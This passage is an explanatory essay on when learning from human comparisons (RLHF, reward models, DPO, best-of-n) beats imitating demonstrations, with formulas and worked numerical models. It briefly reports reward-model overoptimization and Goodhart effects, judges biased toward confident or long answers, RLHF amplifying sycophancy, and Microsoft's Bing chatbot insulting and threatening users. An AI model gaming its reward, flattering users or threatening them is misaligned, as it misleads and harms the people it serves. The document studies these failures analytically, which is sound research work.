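# When learning from human comparisons beats imitating human demonstrations

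## Two kinds of human teaching: demonstrations and comparisons

People can teach an AI system a task in two main ways. They can do the task themselves and have the system copy these *demonstrations*, which is called *imitation*. They can also judge which of two attempts by the system is better. Each judgment is a *comparison*, and training on comparisons is called *preference feedback*, best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the language models behind today's chatbots were trained in both ways.

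According to a common argument, comparisons add something to demonstrations only where people judge better than they perform, or judge with less effort. Whether this is true depends on what each kind of training does to a model, which can be written as a short formula in both cases.

Summarizing posts from the forum Reddit can serve as the example throughout. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to do this in at most 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly forty words. In one post, a 20-year-old man has his first ever date the next day. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants to know what to bring and what to do there. He adds that he had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates.

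The *demonstrators* in this data are the people who wrote the posts, since Reddit users often add a summary to their own posts. The *raters*, who compared summaries, were hired labelers. In other projects the same person does both jobs.

### Imitation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Multiply those probabilities along a whole summary $y$ of a post $x$ and the result is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model writes exactly that summary. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the *policy*, the model seen as a rule for choosing outputs, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Imitation changes $\theta$ so that the demonstrations become more probable, by minimizing

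$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $D$ is the collection of posts with their human summaries and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, the loss is just a total over tokens. Suppose the model gives each of the 48 tokens in a demonstration a probability of 0.5. The whole summary then has a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁵ and a loss of 33.3. Raising each token to 0.6 brings the loss down to 24.5.

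This is the same loss that developers use in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes one difference, which is that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to write summaries rather than posts. For language models, this method is usually called supervised fine-tuning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is closely related to behavioral cloning, a method used in robotics and games.

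The formula doesn't measure how good a demonstration is. The young man's own summary describes a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", which a reader would probably take to mean that he is dating again after a breakup. Imitation raises the probability of that sentence just as it would for a more careful one. During this training, the model also only adjusts its probabilities for text that someone else wrote, without writing any itself.

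### Comparisons and the reward model

Suppose models wrote two summaries of the same post. Summary A mentions that this is the poster's first date ever, that they will cycle, and that he is nervous. Summary B says he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and is asking what to bring. A rater reads the post and picks one summary. The rater's choice carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show how to write a third summary better than both.

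To get something trainable out of many such answers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. Each summary has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A score difference of 1.0 gives 73%, 2.0 gives 88%, and 3.0 gives 95%.

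The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to the score of every summary of the beach post would change no prediction, so the comparisons cannot show whether the best summary of this post is better than the best summary of another. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human summaries averaged 0.

The assumption of a single hidden score is strong. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if real people are not that consistent. It also treats all raters as interchangeable. If half of them always choose A because they want detail, and the other half always choose B because they want brevity, the fitted scores come out equal, just as they would if nobody could tell the two apart. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026),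 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, review extensions that multiply the score difference by a reliability factor for each rater. A rater with a factor of 0.5 would pick the better summary 62% of the time where the standard model predicts 73%. This factor accounts for careless raters but not for raters who want different things, for whom researchers have proposed separate scores for each person or group.

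Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to estimate them. They typically take a copy of the language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the summary the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. A pair that the model scores equally costs 0.69. If it puts the preferred summary ahead by 1.0 the cost falls to 0.31, and if it puts it behind by 1.0 the cost rises to 1.31. For anyone who knows statistics this is close to familiar ground: with the network's internal features held fixed, as Liu and colleagues observe, the fitting is a logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors.

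The reward model is useful because it can score summaries that no human has read. Raters might compare tens of thousands of pairs, and the reward model can then grade millions of new samples. Its scores can be wrong, particularly for samples unlike any the raters saw.

### Three ways to use the scores

The simplest method is *best-of-n*. The policy writes, say, 16 summaries of the beach post, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. The policy's parameters don't change. If the policy writes a very good summary one time in twenty, a batch of 16 contains at least one about 56% of the time, but the developer keeps it only if the reward model ranks it first. In a related method, rejection sampling, developers also fine-tune the policy on the winners, using the imitation loss from above. The policy now learns from text the model itself wrote, and humans contribute through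 the selection.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. In each round the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimization, PPO, which keeps each update small) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The full objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

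The first part is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's own outputs, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. In effect, the penalty subtracts $\beta$ times this log ratio from each summary's score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a summary that scores 2.0 but is a thousand times more probable under the new policy than under the reference ends up with about 1.3.

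According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters because the reward model only estimates quality. Training too hard against it leads to *overoptimization*, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality of the summaries falls.

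The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Preference feedback, in its ideal form, therefore reweights the outputs of the model it started from. Suppose the reference produces A and B equally often and A scores 1.0 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces A about 2.7 times as often as B, and with $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000 times as often. But a summary that the reference produces a million times less often than a rival still needs a score advantage of 13.8 times $\beta$ to become equally likely. A small $\beta$ makes the required advantage small in theory, but a training run that never samples the rare summary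 can't reward it.

Rafailov and colleagues then turned this equation around. If the best policy follows from the scores, the scores also follow from the policy: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the post. In a comparison of two summaries of one post that term cancels. So they put the log-ratio where the reward model's loss has a score, and trained the policy on the comparisons themselves:

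$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w - s_l\big)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big]$$

where $s_w$ is the score that the policy's own probabilities imply for the preferred summary, and $s_l$ is the one they imply for the other.

This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training step makes the policy more likely to produce the preferred summary and less likely to produce the other one, with the largest updates on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't generate any text during training.

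That last feature separates two families of methods. *Online* preference training, such as PPO, uses fresh samples from the current policy, scored by a reward model, though the human comparisons behind that reward model may be months old. *Offline* training, such as DPO, uses a fixed set of comparisons. During training, the policy drifts from the model whose outputs the raters compared, and no new judgments correct it. The DPO loss also depends only on the relative probability of the two summaries, so it can fall while both become less probable. It is unclear where the lost probability goes, but Lambert reports a suspicion that some of it ends up on outputs the data never covered.

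Lambert reads the controlled comparisons as showing that DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than online methods, but many developers use them anyway because they are much simpler to run. Liu and colleagues think that which approach works better depends on the data and on how well each model can represent the preferences.

### The usual order

In practice hardly anyone chooses between demonstrations and comparisons. The standard sequence uses both, in the form that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave it for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of its model GPT-3:

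1. Labelers write demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts in this case, and the developers train the pretrained model to imitate them.
2. Labelers rank outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the developers train a reward model on the rankings. (A ranking of four outputs amounts to six comparisons.)
3. Reinforcement learning improves the imitation-trained model against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, with no further human labels.

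Every later step uses the imitation-trained model. It supplies the starting parameters of the policy and, in the summarization work, those of the reward model too. It is also the reference in the KL penalty, and models of this kind produced most of the outputs that Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers rank. A practical reason for relying on it is that a model fresh from pretraining tends to continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, and a rater choosing between two useless continuations can teach it very little.

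Developers therefore need to know what preference feedback adds to a model already trained on demonstrations, and whether spending the same money on more or better demonstrations would have added as much. Comparing pure imitation with pure preference feedback would be artificial, because the second stage builds on the first.

Training recipes have become more complicated since 2022. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 on about a million demonstrations, mostly machine-written and many from stronger models such as GPT-4o, and then on about a million preference pairs. Some later comparison sets involve no judging. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, developers took the "preferred" answers from a large model and the "rejected" ones from a much smaller model of the same family, assuming that the large model's answers were better.

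Tülu 3 also had a third stage, reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which a program scores the output. The program may run unit tests on code, compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, or put a proof through a proof checker. The optimization is much the same as in RLHF, but the score doesn't depend on a rater's preference. Because such a checker is harder to fool than a reward model, many developers drop the KL penalty. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 got much of their skill at mathematics and code from this kind of training. Their success is evidence of what a reliable checker can do, but it doesn't establish how much a human rater adds on a task like the beach summary, where no program can determine which version is better.

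## What the argument says and what "easier" means

The common argument for comparisons has four steps:

1. A model trained by imitation can at best match the people who wrote the demonstrations.
2. Comparisons can carry information about outputs better than any those people produce. When a rater picks the better of two excellent summaries, the reward model learns something that no demonstration contains.
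3. Comparisons carry this information only if raters can recognize quality that they cannot produce.
4. So where raters lack that ability, comparisons add nothing to demonstrations.

The premises imply only that raters without this ability cannot lift a model *above* its demonstrators. The conclusion that such raters add nothing also assumes that imitation has already brought the model up to the demonstrators' level. If the model still writes worse summaries than its demonstrators, raters who recognize good work only up to their own standard can help it catch up. The assumed limit on imitation is also doubtful, since an imitator can sometimes outperform its demonstrators, for instance by averaging out their individual mistakes.

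"Quality that they cannot produce" is also ambiguous. Suppose a demonstrator writes a good summary 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. A model that imitates her perfectly does the same. If she then reads two of the model's summaries for each post, always notices a careless one, and keeps the better one, 96% of the summaries she keeps are good, because both are careless only 4% of the time. She can write summaries as good as the ones she keeps, but not every time. This gain fits the argument if "cannot produce" means "cannot produce reliably", but is a counterexample if it means "can never produce".

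### Three meanings of "easier"

People often shorten the argument to a slogan: judging is easier than doing. "Easier" can mean at least three things here.

In one sense, "easier" means that a comparison takes less time, money or effort than a demonstration. If a summary takes five minutes to write and a pair of summaries takes one minute to compare, a developer can buy five comparisons for the price of one demonstration, but each comparison gives the model far less information. Only an experiment can show which improves the model more. The savings help a developer with a fixed budget, but they don't raise the limit on how good the model can become, so a developer with unlimited money could ignore them.

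**More accurate.** People can pick the better of two outputs at a level of quality where they couldn't have written either. A model needs this from its raters if it is to surpass its demonstrators. Measuring it takes some care, because a coin flip picks the better output 50% of the time, whereas random typing almost never produces a good one. Someone who identifies the valid one of two proofs 60% of the time, and can write a valid proof 10% of the time, isn't six times better at judging. A fairer test uses pairs in which both outputs are better than the demonstrators' work and asks how far above 50% the raters score. (How much a modest score is worth depends on how their errors carry through training.)

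"Easier" can mean simpler to learn, so that a model needs fewer examples, or a smaller network, to learn to judge well than to perform well. People's abilities don't settle whether this is true, because a person might find both tasks effortless while a network learns one quickly and the other slowly.

Judging can be easier than demonstrating for a person without being easier for a model to learn. In the common example of a diner and a chef, the diner can say within minutes which of two dishes is nicer, but could cook neither. Judging takes less effort here and is also more accurate, partly by definition, because if the goal is a dish that the diner likes, the diner can hardly be wrong about it. The diner can't taste whether the kitchen stored the chicken safely, though. For a model, learning the recipe might be easier than learning the diner's taste, since the recipe fits on one page and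 working out the diner's taste could take hundreds of tastings.

A chess spectator can see at once who won a game that he could never have played himself. He can say just as quickly which of two moves on turn 20 was better, but his answer is probably not much more accurate than a guess. Anyone who could compare moves reliably could also play well, because a typical position has around 30 legal moves and 29 comparisons would find the best one. Comparing moves accurately therefore takes the same skill as playing accurately, and choosing a move by comparisons is slower than choosing it directly.

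Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, make a related exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging whether "yes" is right amounts to answering the question. They add that evaluating is again easier than answering when the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

Checking a mathematical proof is the standard example of accurate judging. A mathematician may be able to check in a week a proof that she would never have found. For a routine exercise, however, she might write her own proof in two minutes but need ten to find the flaw in a student's, so judging takes longer and is no more accurate than writing.

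A novice who reviews code by two experts shows the opposite combination. The novice can choose a version within seconds, but may well pick the one with tidier comments and miss that it loses data when two users save at once. If tidy comments drive the choice, a reward model will learn that rule very quickly, but the judgments will be nearly worthless. They would be more useful if the novice could run both programs, since noticing a crash takes no expertise.

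Finally, some tasks are easier for people to do than to evaluate, in every sense of "easier". Someone asked to write a paragraph in her own style succeeds automatically, but she has to think about which of two imitations sounds more like her, and she may get it wrong. Leike gives a similar example in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he says that signing your name is much easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature. An audience member pointed out that the reverse is true of digital signatures, because only the holder of a secret key can sign but everyone can verify. Leike cares about whether evaluation is easier on the tasks people are interested in, and he claims that it is for academic research, including research on AI alignment.

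### "When" and "only when"

The argument contains two claims that people often confuse. The first is that raters' ability to recognize quality beyond the demonstrators' level is sufficient for comparisons to add something, and the second is that this ability is necessary. A developer needs the first claim to justify paying for comparisons, while someone arguing that comparisons are useless for a particular task needs the second. A successful RLHF project doesn't establish either claim, since it may have succeeded for a different reason.

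The "when" claim fails if raters judge well but training still gains nothing. This can happen if the reward model doesn't learn the pattern in the raters' choices, or if the policy never samples the better outputs.

The "only when" claim fails if comparisons help even when the raters recognize nothing beyond what people can already do. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, describes such a case in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A person teaches a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot can't move that fast. It could stack the blocks in ten seconds, but the person never takes that long. It can also fail just as the person does.

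This robot cannot reproduce the 95% of demonstrations that show fast stacking. It can lower its imitation loss only by making the remaining 5%, in which the blocks fall, more probable, so the best imitator drops the blocks every time. A rater who compared a slow, standing tower with a collapsed one would correct this immediately. The rater doesn't need to recognize work above human level to do so, because the robot will never stack blocks as well as the rater does.

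A defender of "only when" could answer that nobody can demonstrate good stacking *with the robot's limitations*, so people do judge it better than they perform it. A person could slow down on purpose, but only after finding out what the robot can and cannot do. If "performing" always means performing with the model's body and abilities, though, people can perform hardly any task, and the condition excludes almost nothing. For the claim to have any content, someone has to measure human performance separately from what the model turns out to need.

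It also matters whether the claim is about one person or about two groups of people. Say that summaries have a quality from 0 to 10. Novice labelers write at level 3 and can rank summaries reliably up to level 5, while experts wrote the demonstrations at level 7. Each novice judges better than she writes, and her comparisons of summaries near level 7 are still guesses. Now take an editor who writes at level 7 and can't tell apart any summaries above that. This editor has no personal advantage in judging, but could greatly improve a model that had learned from demonstrators at level 5. (The editor could also write new demonstrations, and then the choice depends on cost.)

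The outcome thus depends on how the highest quality at which raters still choose correctly compares with the quality the model has learned from demonstrations. Whether any individual judges better than she performs is a separate question. In the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit users wrote the demonstrations and hired labelers compared the summaries, so an improvement could mean that the labelers were more careful, even if judging a summary were no easier than writing one. Testing the claim about individuals would require the same people to do both jobs.

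### Who has made the argument

Most published versions of the argument claim only that comparisons work better when judging is easier than demonstrating, and several switch between using "easier" to mean less work and using it to mean greater accuracy. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They use "easier" to mean less labor, less effort, fewer insights, or lower computational complexity. Labor and effort are measures of work. The number of insights needed is closer to accuracy, because more hours can't always make up for a missing insight. Computational complexity measures the steps a computer needs to find or check a solution, which doesn't directly show what people can judge or what a network can learn.

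They write that if the assumption holds, users can train agents to solve tasks that the users could not solve themselves. This conclusion requires the users' judgments to be accurate, because judgments that only take little effort would not be enough to train such agents.

They also argue that copying a person does not typically lead to strongly superhuman performance, which is a weaker claim than saying it never can. For example, to demonstrate a good game of Go, a person has to know which moves lead to a win, whereas a rater can look at the result and leave the agent to work out which moves produced it.

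Two examples from Leike and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of judge. They call evaluating a fantasy novel very difficult and expensive, since someone has to read the whole book. For research papers they point to peer review, where the judges are mostly people who write such papers themselves. Their one "only when" claim is that unaided people can use this method only on tasks whose outcomes they can evaluate, which excludes tasks such as writing raw machine code. Raters can judge well enough to meet that requirement without judging any better than they perform.

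Leike later repeated the basic claim in an interview with 80,000 Hours, again limiting it to "a lot of tasks that we care about".

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) lists the two meanings as separate goals. One is to solve tasks where people can recognize the desired behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. The other is to use little of people's time. Raters watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and usually answered in three to five seconds, so 700 comparisons would take about 47 minutes at four seconds each. The paper also reports that people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, but this doesn't support the slogan because it doesn't involve demonstrations.

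The boldest version comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models. Many of the developers at first preferred demonstrations, which give a denser signal, but changed their minds partly because RLHF saved money and time. They also argue that a model trained on demonstrations learns from the badly written ones too, and that the skill of the best writers caps its performance. But raters can give useful feedback on answers they could not have written, much as people who can't paint can still criticize paintings.

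The paper's evidence fits parts of this argument. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after the developers looked closely at 180 examples and found that the model's answers were often competitive with the human-written ones. They then collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, about fifty for every demonstration. If imitation had already made the model as good as its demonstrators, comparisons were a reasonable way to seek further gains. But 180 examples are few, and matching an average writer is far from reaching the cap set by the best one.

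The developers also saw the worst answers disappear over successive rounds of RLHF. This supports the point about badly written demonstrations. It is weaker evidence for the analogy with art critics, because raters only have to recognize bad writing to remove bad answers, while the analogy requires them to tell very good answers from even better ones.

Meta's developers also suggest that people are "arguably" more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them. Their reward model for helpfulness gives an indirect check, since it can only predict choices that follow some pattern. It predicted raters' choices about 81% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time, close to chance, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Even perfect consistency wouldn't guarantee accuracy, because raters can agree on the wrong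 answer.

In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues restate the argument mostly on practical grounds. They note that good demonstrations are expensive and slow to collect, and that comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch. That may well be true, but the candidates may be far from ideal, and choosing between two mediocre answers should be easier than writing an ideal one. A harder test of the claim would be choosing between two nearly ideal answers. Liu and colleagues separately note that no single demonstration is the correct answer for tone, politeness or harmlessness.

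Looking back on his RLHF work in 2023, Christiano wrote that imitation had worked nearly as well at the time, although he expected RLHF to become more important. This is consistent with the argument, because a model that writes worse than its demonstrators can still learn a lot by copying them. Judgments of writing better than theirs matter little until the model catches up.

One critic found this hard to believe so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which the critic thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also become much stronger and that ChatGPT was far easier for the public to use. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The critic replied that good dialogues would have been much harder to collect, especially for stopping the model from saying controversial things. This is an argument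 about effort, and it could be right even if raters had no advantage in accuracy. Another participant guessed that the two methods differ little in producing good answers and more in preventing bad ones, which is close to what Meta reported a few months later.

The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted and threatened users in early 2023. Some observers believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, and that fine-tuning on highly rated data would have worked much better. Outsiders didn't know how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

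The closest thing to a controlled test in this exchange was a comparison of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained without reinforcement learning, to text-davinci-003, trained with it. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. However, OpenAI had apparently fine-tuned the older model on outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so human judgments had already shaped the model that represented imitation. The two models may also have differed in their other training data. The modest difference is therefore better evidence about whether reinforcement learning beats simpler ways of using people's ratings than about whether ratings add anything to demonstrations.

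## How much an imperfect judge can add: a worked model

Most raters pick the better of two summaries more often than chance, but not always. A small model can show how much their comparisons can help. The model is only an illustration, since real quality isn't a single number and needn't follow a bell curve.

### One round of best-of-n

Suppose a policy has finished imitation training, and the quality of its summaries of one post follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A judge scores each summary, and the score equals the true quality plus normal noise that has nothing to do with quality. Let $r$ be the correlation between score and quality across the policy's own summaries. (In the earlier formulas $r$ stood for a reward. Here it is a correlation.)

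In best-of-$n$, the winning summary's score lies, on average, $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean score, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws: 1.03 for $n=4$ and 1.77 for $n=16$. Some of that lead is luck. A summary whose score is $k$ standard deviations above the mean has, on average, a quality only $r \times k$ standard deviations above the mean. The expected improvement over a random summary is therefore

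$$\text{gain} = r \, s \, m_n$$

Developers can't observe $r$ directly, but they can sometimes estimate how often a judge picks the better of two random samples. Under the same assumptions, that accuracy is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove both formulas in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, which studies judges that choose between computer programs before anyone runs them. They point out that the first formula is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much a population improves when breeders select on an imperfect measurement.

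| Judge's accuracy on pairs | $r$ | Gain, best of 4 | Gain, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.16 $s$ | 0.28 $s$ |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 $s$ | 0.55 $s$ |
| 73% | 0.66 | 0.68 $s$ | 1.17 $s$ |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 $s$ | 1.68 $s$ |
| 100% | 1 | 1.03 $s$ | 1.77 $s$ |

If the policy's summaries average 6 out of 10 and $s$ is one point, a judge who is right 73% of the time raises the average to about 7.2 by choosing from 16 samples. This judge's noise is slightly larger than the spread in quality. A judge who is right 55% of the time has noise more than six times the spread and still adds a quarter of a point.

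Adding candidates compensates poorly for an inaccurate judge, because $m_n$ grows very slowly with $n$. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with 61.5% accuracy needs 907 candidates to match a judge with 79.4% accuracy choosing from 8.

Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule. If training reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, the gain in this model is $r\,s\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The factor $r\,s$ is the same as before, but $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ is now the measure of how hard the developer selects.

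The $r$ in the model above is the correlation among answers to the same prompt, which can be much lower than the correlation across all answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.47, but much of it came from prompts where all the answers were good or all were bad. Among answers to the same prompt, it was 0.27. The model predicts that such a judge captures 27% of the gain from perfect selection. GPT-5 captured 21%, partly because it gave identical scores to two thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg asked it which of two answers was better, it captured 61%, though on a separate set of pairs that included some easy ones. This is a practical reason to collect comparisons instead of scores, at least from this judge.

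### What remains of "only"

The earlier demonstrator, who kept the better of two summaries, never missed a careless one. Suppose instead that she judges with only 60% accuracy, but sees 16 summaries for each post, from a policy that writes exactly as she does, and keeps the one she thinks is best. The summaries she keeps are still 0.55 $s$ better on average than the ones she writes, a level that about 29% of her drafts reach.

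In this model, comparisons help whenever $r$ is above zero, which means that the judge ranks *the model's own samples* better than chance. The formula doesn't include how well the judge writes, so comparisons can help even where people don't judge better than they perform. They don't help if the judge is a chess spectator who can only guess between two moves, because $r$ is then zero.

The original argument is stronger as a claim about how far comparisons can take a model. Suppose the developer trains the policy to imitate the winners of a best-of-16 round judged at 73% accuracy, then repeats the process. The winners vary less than the original summaries did, but the judge's noise stays the same, so accuracy falls to about 70% and the second round adds roughly 0.87 $s$, compared with 1.17 $s$ in the first. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that better summaries are no harder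 to judge. For novices who can rank summaries only up to level 5, $r$ falls towards zero once all the samples are above that level. The first round can improve the policy even if the judge can't assess work above the demonstrators' level, but later rounds increasingly depend on that ability.

The formula also contains $s$. If a policy writes the same summary every time, even a perfect judge has nothing to choose from.

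### Spending the same hours on demonstrations

A positive gain can still be a bad purchase. Let $g$ be the gap between the demonstrators' average quality and the policy's, and suppose that a batch of new demonstrations closes a share $c$ of it. Comparisons are the better purchase when

$$r\,s\,m_n > c\,g$$

At the earlier figures of five minutes per demonstration and one minute per comparison, about 830 hours of work produces either 10,000 demonstrations or 50,000 comparisons. We assume that each doubling of the demonstrations closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the policy and its demonstrators. We also assume that the comparisons produce a reward model with 65% accuracy, so that best-of-16 adds 0.80 $s$. If a developer already has 10,000 demonstrations, another 10,000 doubles the collection, which is better than collecting comparisons only if the policy trails its demonstrators by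 more than 4 $s$, a very large gap. If the developer has only 500, adding 10,000 multiplies the collection by 21 and closes about 62% of the gap, so the break-even point falls to 1.3 $s$.

Once the policy matches its demonstrators, $g$ is zero and more demonstrations of the same kind add nothing, however cheap they are. The imitation loss gives the same answer. If the demonstrations come from the distribution that the policy already produces, the average training update is

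$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = 0$$

Each demonstration raises its own probability and lowers the others', and across many demonstrations these changes cancel out. Selection still works at that point because the policy's outputs still vary.

*Better* demonstrations would open a new gap between the policy and the people it imitates. Suppose the developer spends the 830 hours on experts, who write fewer summaries in that time, and training on these summaries closes half the gap. This beats the comparisons if the experts' summaries are more than 1.6 $s$ better than the policy's.

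The time each comparison takes matters less than one might expect. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If a comparison took as long as a demonstration, the developer would get 10,000 comparisons instead of 50,000. At 1.1 points per doubling, accuracy would fall from 65% to about 62.5%, and the gain would fall from 0.80 $s$ to 0.67 $s$. Very small collections are riskier. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where a large reward model stood in for the human raters, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The first 33 hours of comparing might therefore add almost nothing, while the same hours would produce 400 demonstrations.

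Experiments with fixed budgets show roughly this pattern. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports more than 1,000 training runs on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, with budgets of up to 20,000 examples. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. As budgets grew, the best mixtures contained a larger share of comparisons. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples that were 25% demonstrations worked about as well as training on 20,000 that were 75% demonstrations. Leaving out demonstrations hurt performance, especially in mathematics, where using under a tenth of the budget for demonstrations first improved results considerably.

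Raghavendra and colleagues estimate from published prices that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison. They also simulated cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, and comparisons remained the better use of additional money unless demonstrations were much cheaper. The experiments were limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and relied on GPT-4o to generate some of the training data and grade two of the tasks. They also used DPO or a similar offline method, so they don't test the best-of-n formula itself.

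### Noise shrinks the gain and bias can reverse it

So far the judge's errors have been random. Now let the judge also like a confident tone:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + w \times \text{confidence} + \text{noise}$$

We assume that quality and confidence, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of −0.5, because the most confident summaries tend to contain claims that aren't in the post. The judge has the same noise as the 73% judge. If it gives confidence no weight ($w=0$), best-of-16 gains 1.17 $s$. The gain falls to 0.58 $s$ at $w=1$ and to zero at $w=2$. At $w=3$ the judge picks the better summary only 44% of the time, and the summary it selects from 16 is on average 0.31 $s$ worse than a random one.

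In general, selection lowers quality when the covariance between the judge's errors and quality is negative and larger in size than the variance of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive the formula behind this rule in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. It implies that selection can lower quality only if the judge's errors vary more than quality does, so a slight preference for confident summaries isn't enough.

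A bias can even help at first. If longer summaries tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, a judge who gives length a weight of 1 gains 1.28 $s$, more than the unbiased judge. The bias becomes harmful when selection pushes length beyond the point where it still indicates quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the falls in true quality that it measured mainly to this kind of failure, because independent normal noise can only shrink the gain. Real reward models have favored longer answers regardless of content since the first RLHF language models, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

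More raters reduce noise but not a bias they share. If three independent raters with 73% accuracy average their scores, the gain rises from 1.17 $s$ to 1.48 $s$. A hundred raters with 55% accuracy would together reach about 82%. A reward model trained on many comparisons can average out random mistakes similarly, so even weak raters can be useful in large numbers. But if all the raters overvalue confidence with $w=3$, removing the noise completely increases the loss from 0.31 $s$ to 0.33 $s$.

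Without the normal distribution, even high accuracy on pairs is no guarantee. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact formula for what best-of-n does to the average of any property of the outputs. Applied to quality, it gives

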